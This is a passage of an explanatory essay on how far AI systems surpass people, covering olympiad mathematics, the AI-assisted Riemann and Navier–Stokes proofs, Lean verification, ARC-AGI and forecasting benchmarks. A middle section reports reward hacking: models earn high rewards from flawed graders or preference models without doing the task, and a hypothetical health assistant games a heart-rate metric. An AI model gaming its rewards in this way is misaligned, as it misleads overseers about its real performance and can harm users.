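They also predict that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, however complex it is for humans. But under the formula above, if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore choose problems of a suitable difficulty. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, which describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept only training problems that their model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. A verifier for cancer cures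 would not help a program that never came close to producing one, unless easier problems could first teach it the necessary skills.

By 2026 this kind of training had greatly improved even small models. A team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained one, SU-01, on 8,967 problems with checkable answers and then on the quality of whole proofs. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* that, when answering directly, SU-01 reached bronze-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils.

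### Combining what no single person knows

A model that has read medicine, law and engineering can answer questions in all three, which no human expert can do. Zhang and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If ten specialists are each always right in one field and guess among four options in the other nine, each scores 100 per cent on a tenth of the questions and 25 per cent on the rest, or 32.5 per cent overall.

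A model that copied the ten specialists exactly would also score 32.5 per cent. But on any question, the right answer makes up 32.5 per cent of their answers and each wrong answer only 22.5 per cent, because the guesses are spread evenly. With enough data, a model that always picks the most common answer gets every question right without identifying which specialist knows the subject.

Outside their own field, real people tend to share misconceptions instead of guessing at random. If the nine non-specialists all believe the same wrong answer, it outnumbers the specialist's correct answer nine to one, and the model repeats the misconception.

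The proof is also about questions that some specialist can already answer. Solving an open problem may require combining a fact from one field with a method from another to reach a conclusion nobody has yet drawn. Zhang and colleagues say their theory would need different assumptions to cover such reasoning, so the evidence here has to come from cases. *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed to have proved the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, together with the company's model Claude, although he admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Two independent groups soon declared "full confidence" in the computer-checked proof, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* in Hindustan Times. If the proof holds up, a person and a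 machine did together what probably neither could have done alone, but Claude's breadth of knowledge is only one possible reason.

### Searching for longer

A developer can improve a model's answers by using more computation on each one. The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common reply. This works like the judges' vote, except that one model casts all the votes. With 16 attempts per question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the mathematics exam rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

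Voting fails when the model usually makes the same mistake. A verifier can still pick out the right answer if only one attempt produces it, whereas without one nobody would know which attempt was right. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 384 is right is 1 − 0.99³⁸⁴, or about 98 per cent.

The number 384 comes from the system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the 2026 IMO. It used three versions of one model, and worked on each problem as follows:

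1. The three versions write 384 proofs between them, following eight different sets of instructions.
2. Two of the versions judge every proof eight times each. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, adds the judges' criticisms, and asks for 192 revised proofs.
4. It repeats the judging and revising for up to eight rounds in all.

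The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The full run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips, while contestants attempt the same problems by hand in nine hours.

SU-01 gained from a similar loop of checking and repairing its own proofs. Li and colleagues report that it rose from bronze level to 35 points on the 2025 IMO problems, the minimum for a gold medal. It also scored 35 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, matching the highest reported total among 340 human competitors.

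Extra time helped only a little. Moshkov and colleagues' system settled on all six of its proofs within the first 100 minutes of the contest's 4.5-hour sessions and made no further progress before the deadline. They left it running afterwards, and after more than eight hours it found a better attempt at one of the two failed problems, though it never improved on the other. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave the new attempt 4 points out of 7.

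In their development tests, doubling one model's attempts helped little, but adding a second model solved problems that the first could not. This fits the arithmetic of the judges, since a model's repeated attempts tend to share its weaknesses.

The system's judges also had shared weaknesses. They gave its contest proofs about 32 points, as did a separate panel of models. This differed from the official result by two points, all on the two problems the system had failed. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in model-based checking. The error was small, but it fell on the hardest problems, where people would most want to rely on the check.

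### When the check is missing or can be fooled

The system at the IMO had to use models as judges because a written proof has no answer key. Many other tasks are even harder to check. Guo and colleagues say, for example, that dependable rewards are difficult to construct for writing. A developer can train a second model to predict which of two texts people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. But then the first model can learn to get high rewards without writing any better, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

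Even a correct check may test the wrong thing. Li and colleagues point out that a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so a program that checks only the number rewards bad proofs along with good ones. They used a model that reads the whole proof instead, but this again created the risk that SU-01 would earn rewards through defects in the grading system, so they had to filter out garbled and highly repetitive responses before grading. A system that scores well without doing the task is a nuisance in a mathematics competition, but it could be dangerous if it were acting in the world.

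Silver and Sutton are optimistic about finding better checks. They argue that relying on human approval limits what a model can learn, because a model rewarded according to an expert's opinion cannot learn a strategy the expert fails to appreciate. For example, they would judge a cake recipe by having someone eat the cake, since an expert who only reads the recipe may reject an excellent one. In their "era of experience", AI systems will act over months or years and learn from measured consequences, such as exam results, crop yields or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation for this.

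Many things can be measured, but few are exactly what people want. A health assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate could recommend drugs that slow the heart. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to continually adjust which measurements count, though they accept that this gives no guarantee. They also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered games and simulations but not open-ended real-world problems. The main uncertainty in their argument is whether reinforcement learning can now handle such problems.

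Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says language models are becoming very good at writing code, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At a conference in June 2026 he was milder, describing better language models as a possible path but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

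Yann LeCun argues that errors accumulate when a program writes one word at a time, as Financial Express explains in *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*. If each word had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer would avoid such an error only 37 per cent of the time, and a very long one almost never would. This argument has become less convincing, at least for mathematics. SU-01 can reason over more than 100,000 words and word fragments and still reach a correct proof. The calculation assumes that the model never detects its mistakes, but models trained with reinforcement learning often do.

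His argument about the physical world is much stronger. Text and code are fairly predictable sequences, while data from cameras and other sensors is messy. A teenager can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours because they already know how objects behave, but an AI system needs millions of miles of simulated practice. LeCun wants machines to learn how objects behave from reality, by building "world models" that predict the consequences of an action before the machine takes it. Medals in mathematics don't answer his argument, since mathematics doesn't require predicting how physical objects behave.

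Like LeCun, Silver and Sutton recommend world models and think that imitating text is not enough. They disagree with him mostly about how much of the present technology will survive. None of the three argues that machines must stop at the human level.

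## The record so far: where machines have passed people and where they have not

If average human ability were a barrier, machines' progress should have slowed when they reached it. AI Impacts used the history of particular tasks to estimate how long machines took to cross the human range, from the performance of a beginner or ordinary adult to that of the best person alive.

Machines took about 49 years to cross the range of human skill in chess, and more than 30 in Go. On ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, they took about three years, from 2012 to 2015. But the ImageNet range is narrower, because it runs only from a person who has not practised the categories to one who has.

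Chess programs moved slowly through the range of human skill, but they did not pause at the level of the typical club player. Their ratings rose at the roughly steady rate that Ord describes. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Go programs got stuck at a level well above the average player. In 2013, a program called Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone head start to beat a professional. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a head start in 2016, after DeepMind had combined neural networks with search. The level at which progress stalled depended on the method, and progress resumed when somebody found a better one.

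These histories are biased because researchers can time a crossing only after it has finished, so tasks on which machines are still below the median are left out. The median was no barrier in the recorded cases, but we can't infer from them on how many other tasks machines will pass it.

### From set problems to open problems

Recent progress in mathematics has been much faster. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Professional mathematicians wrote the hardest group, Tier 4, to be about as difficult as real research, but with answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the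 last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole. The errors can't explain much of the rise. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the early score of 5 per cent would have been about 9 per cent of the rest (5 ÷ 0.58).

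The median adult would presumably score zero on Tier 4, and so might many professional mathematicians outside their own fields. But every Tier 4 problem had a known answer, so open problems are a better test of whether machines can go beyond what people have worked out. AI systems began to solve those too in 2026.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In July, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's top model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

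### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. Another of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is, roughly, to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or the equations can break down.

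On 31 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the words "Augustus Mirabilis" online. According to Hindustan Times, people at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a batch of mathematics problems, and a week later it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Business Today, citing The Guardian, reports that the effort cost 15 million dollars and used 10,000 AI systems.

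Alpöge had been working on the same problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and a bitter argument over credit followed. Critics accused OpenAI of bullying the two men, according to Understanding AI. Mathematicians also complained that the company had relied on earlier research more than it acknowledged, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which draws on a BBC report. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own. In early December, mathematicians were still less confident in OpenAI's proof than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

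The complaint makes it harder to say how much of the solution came from the machine, but it does not make OpenAI's result worthless, since nearly every proof builds on earlier work. An effort with 10,000 systems is also closer to a large research organisation than to one mathematician, so we can learn little from it about how a single system compares with a single person.

### The Riemann hypothesis

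The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They follow no obvious pattern, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a good way to estimate how many there are below a given number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below 1 million, and Gauss's method gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

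In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors to what mathematicians now call the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

He extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

If that is true, Gauss's estimate is never far off. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, under the hypothesis, the error is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for every x of at least 2,657. At 1 million this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129. Anyone with a computer can count the primes below a million, but the hypothesis also covers numbers too large for anyone ever to reach by counting.

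Claude had already tried the problem and failed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version had made progress only on a related question, the share of these zeros that can be proved to lie where Riemann expected. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

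Most people expected a long wait. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of about 17 million lines, along with a four-page note. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

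### What a Lean check certifies

A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. It starts from a few axioms and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it makes sense for the kernel to check Claude's work because Claude produces text from learned probabilities and can be only nearly right, whereas the kernel applies its rules literally.

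Even so, "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained why in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, that sets out four questions to ask of any such claim. On 21 November, volunteers answered all four for the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics). The Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

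1. Is the statement correct? A program could prove something easier and give it a famous name. Alpöge used the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year earlier.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
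4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? The kernel has had bugs, so volunteers also used checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. For two of the checkers there is also a mathematical guarantee that no invalid proof can get past them, provided that set theory itself is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a detailed log of his own checks of the proof. One checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few additional checks were still running on 22 November. Sutherland put the chance of an error at roughly zero, according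 to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows why people need to ask Buzzard's questions. About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. Three papers without Lean code have also been retracted because of a sign error.

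The checks leave very little doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The joint statement covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other functions (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

Lean does not supply an explanation that a person can follow. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that working through an ordinary paper should give the reader a deep understanding of why the result is true. He trusts the computer, which checks proofs much more strictly than he does, but he does not yet understand this one. The proof may become easier to study, as Datta reports that one team cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.

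Alpöge's announcement led Alessandro Masullo to release his own proof within hours. It was an unfinished 900-page draft he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. People who examined it with the help of AI soon found possible problems, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*.

### How much of the proof was Claude's?

Nearly everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge. He says serious work began on 6 October, with attempts to adapt existing methods. On 20 October he was looking at the distribution of primes, among other approaches. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when several methods fitted together. The generalised version followed a day later.

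Alpöge says he chose the direction. Claude suggested important ideas for combining known methods into a new argument, some from areas outside Alpöge's expertise. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites early reviewers who think a central idea was to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, results about equations in finite number systems, to the ordinary integers.

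Alpöge has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so outsiders cannot check this account. He works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof the day after the company first sold shares to the public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making Claude's contribution look large. But Alpöge has wanted to solve this problem since childhood, so he has little personal reason to play down his own part.

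Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That may be right, but it goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The proof shows what Claude could do when steered by Alpöge, who had won a prize as America's top young researcher in mathematics and had spent years preparing for this problem. It would be useful to know how far the same model would get with an average mathematics graduate, or on its own.

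The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk. No journal had published a human-readable account by December 2026, so the institute cannot make an award before the end of 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", IBTimes Australia reports. He called the announcement historic but expects understanding the proof to be long and difficult work.

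### Puzzles that ordinary people used to win

No mathematician could prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof is little help in comparing machines with the average person. Chollet's ARC puzzles are more useful for that, because ordinary people can do them. In each one, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

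On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, people averaged 60 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Models went from far below the average person to far above in 14 months.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had meanwhile made a harder one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July.

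GPT-6 Astra then got two scores on the same day in September, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, because it was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model information from the game and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model has in front of it as it works.

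The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one better shows what Astra can do with good supporting software. Since the model was the same in both runs, much of its remaining trouble with the standard set-up probably came from handling a long history of moves rather than from failing to work out the rules. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

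### Where people are still ahead

Machines have improved less at physical work than at mathematics. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which programs control a simulated robot doing household chores, the winner earned only 26 per cent of the available marks. Human operators had completed the same chores by remote control to provide training examples. Robots have probably improved since then, and machines can do some physical work well, such as driving taxis in several cities. But people who forecast AGI often leave out manual jobs. In a 2026 survey, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would surpass nearly all professionals in mainly non-physical occupations.

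Machines are also weak at long projects without supervision. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated this length at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

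A success rate of one half is poor for unsupervised work. If a project had five 16-hour stages, each with an even chance of success, and nobody corrected a failed stage, the whole project would succeed about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). A model that repaired its own mistakes or had a human supervisor would do better. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

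Open-ended research is harder still, because the researcher has to decide which question to pursue and when the evidence is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written the papers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are a small sample, and these researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents did all the engineering but failed at the judgement the research required.

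This fits what is known about training on outcomes, which works best when a verifier can check each attempt. Lean is an excellent verifier for mathematical proofs, but nothing comparable can judge whether a research result is interesting or a room is tidy enough.

### The sceptics' case

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. He argued that making models larger no longer improved them as much as it once had. Companies had turned to extra training for existing models, which he compared to tuning up a car. He drew on Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks cope badly with situations unlike their training data.

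Newport's essay has held up poorly as a prediction. It came out a month after models had scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, and within about a year they had solved nearly all of its problems. He was more accurate about the method, since much of the progress in mathematics does seem to have come from further training on problems with checkable answers, but this tuning improved the models far more than he expected.

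He could fairly reply that higher scores in mathematics do not make a machine better in general. Understanding AI describes a possible world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). The record supports him, at least if AGI has to include long projects and open-ended research. It supports his older claim about unfamiliar situations less well. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be unfamiliar, and Astra did well on them even with the standard harness. A defender of Marcus could say that companies have had months to train their models on similar games. To rule that out, researchers would need tasks that resemble nothing in the training data, and they can't easily find such tasks while the companies keep that data secret.

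## Tasks where greater intelligence may add little

The outcomes of some tasks depend on chance, or on facts that nobody can measure, so even the best possible reasoner would often get them wrong. Greater intelligence would not help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin, for example. People usually explain a machine's poor performance by saying that it is not good enough yet, but this explanation may not apply to such tasks. If many important problems are of this kind, machines could become far more capable than people and still add little to solving them.

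### What a perfect forecaster scores

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes because the outcome is partly random or unmeasurable. Forecasting has an exact way to separate it from the forecaster's own mistakes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

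Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecast is q. The event happens with probability p, which gives a score of (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the term p(1 − p), because it does not depend on the forecast. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero when q equals p.

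If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who says 60% therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over a blind guess.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. On any single question, luck moves the gap between these two forecasters' scores by about 0.09, nine times the gap itself. They would have to answer about 340 such questions before the better forecaster's lead was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

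A small improvement in forecasting can still be worth a lot of money. If a contract with a 70 per cent chance of paying a dollar sells for 60 cents on a betting market, the buyer makes 10 cents on average, a return of 17 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played a part too.

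The formula also treats p as fixed, but p depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate may have a 70 per cent chance of winning an election given the public polls, and a 95 per cent chance given interviews with thousands more voters. That extra information lowers the irreducible part of the score from 0.21 to less than 0.05. A machine that reasons no better than a person about the same facts could still forecast better by finding more facts.

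### Chaos and problems that cost too much to solve

Some things are hard to predict even when chance plays no part. In 1961 the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, but the number in the computer's memory had been 0.506127. The new simulation followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather. This sensitivity to tiny differences at the start is called chaos.

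Errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Real weather forecasts would gain less, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and spread to larger ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

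Chaos limits only some predictions. Nobody can know whether it will rain in London on 14 July 2030, but we can predict that the city will be warmer in July than in January. People can also solve a problem without predicting when it will occur, as when a town builds flood defences without knowing the date of the next storm.

Other problems have an exact answer that takes too long to compute. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 60 towns, there are about 7 × 10^79 possible routes, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods avoid checking every route, but the work required by the best known method that guarantees the shortest one roughly doubles with each extra town. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more towns in the same time. A better mathematician might find a fast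 method, since nobody has proved that one is impossible, but most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

These limits apply to every reasoner, but chess showed that people are far from reaching them. A delivery company will also accept a route a few per cent longer than the shortest.

### Chollet's upper bound

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, made a more general argument in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, which fits his older definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. A mind cannot learn more from its experience than the experience contains, just as an engine cannot turn more energy into motion than its fuel contains.

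Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, whereas most people think of it as making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He accepts that even clever people fall slightly short of the limit, and that machines will have faster processing and perfect memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

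Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. This may be because there is not much more to know about choosing a place to eat.

It is easy to accept that a bound exists, but Chollet's posts give much less reason to think that people are close to it, and Hutter could not settle whether they are. Small gains near a bound can also matter a great deal in long tasks, because mistakes accumulate. If the success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

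### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think machines far outperform people mainly where speed matters, as in chess, and that speed matters in relatively few real tasks (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In many other areas, they predict that unavoidable error will be high and that people already perform close to the limit.

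They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. By trained humans they mean particularly teams, especially those with simple automated tools. They admit that the terms are a little loose, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

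Even when irreducible error is high, people may be well short of the best possible accuracy. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015, according to Hindustan Times, that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were clearly well short of the limit. The prediction concerns whether superforecasters are also short of it.

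The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly disprove the two predictions, though a critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that events have already disproved them or soon will.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting. Half of the questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices. Epoch AI explains that scores range from 0 to 100 per cent, and that an uninformed guess scores 50.

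In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily explain the gap. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

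This comparison rests on little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had an outcome by August 2026, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It also complains that some market questions were about things like whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

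ForecastBench doesn't meet the terms of the prediction, because the humans, though trained, were not working as a team, and many of the questions had nothing to do with geopolitics. The institute says its results fit parity better than outperformance.

Another difficulty is that forecasters saw market prices when they answered the market questions, so a system can do well by repeating them. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with those prices. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate.

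Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market on the same questions, and Cassi's advantage on its own questions was slightly larger (0.022). We would expect these results if little room for improvement remained, but also if there were plenty of room and nobody had yet found out how to use it.

### Contests against people

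On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres, how many people outside one cruise ship would catch hantavirus, and what Brent crude would cost, according to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*.

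This was a real defeat for human forecasters, but it is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Only some of the questions were geopolitical, and people competed as individuals. The winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as good. Shortly before the result, Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that contests like this are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

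Metaculus runs a stricter test, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals won by about 20 points per question, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 29 points (*AI forecasting in 2026*). By spring 2026 their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported a lead of 0.26 points in the summer round, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

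FutureEval comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor described because it uses a team of trained people, though its questions also cover subjects such as science and health. The machines have not outperformed the team, so the prediction about forecasting still holds as of December 2026.

The explanation behind the prediction, that the professionals are already close to the limit, is more doubtful. Bots almost closed the gap with them in about a year. If the explanation is right, the bots' scores should now level off near the professionals' rather than pull well ahead. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that bots would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, so the answer may come fairly soon.

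De Neufville used to think AI would struggle because it lacks the judgement people get from living. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. The Brier formula allows for this kind of advantage because it comes from knowing more about the event.

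Accurate forecasts of this type may still leave many problems unsolved. A government deciding whether to require a vaccine needs to know how deaths would change if it did, which is a conditional forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought it was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

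### Persuasion

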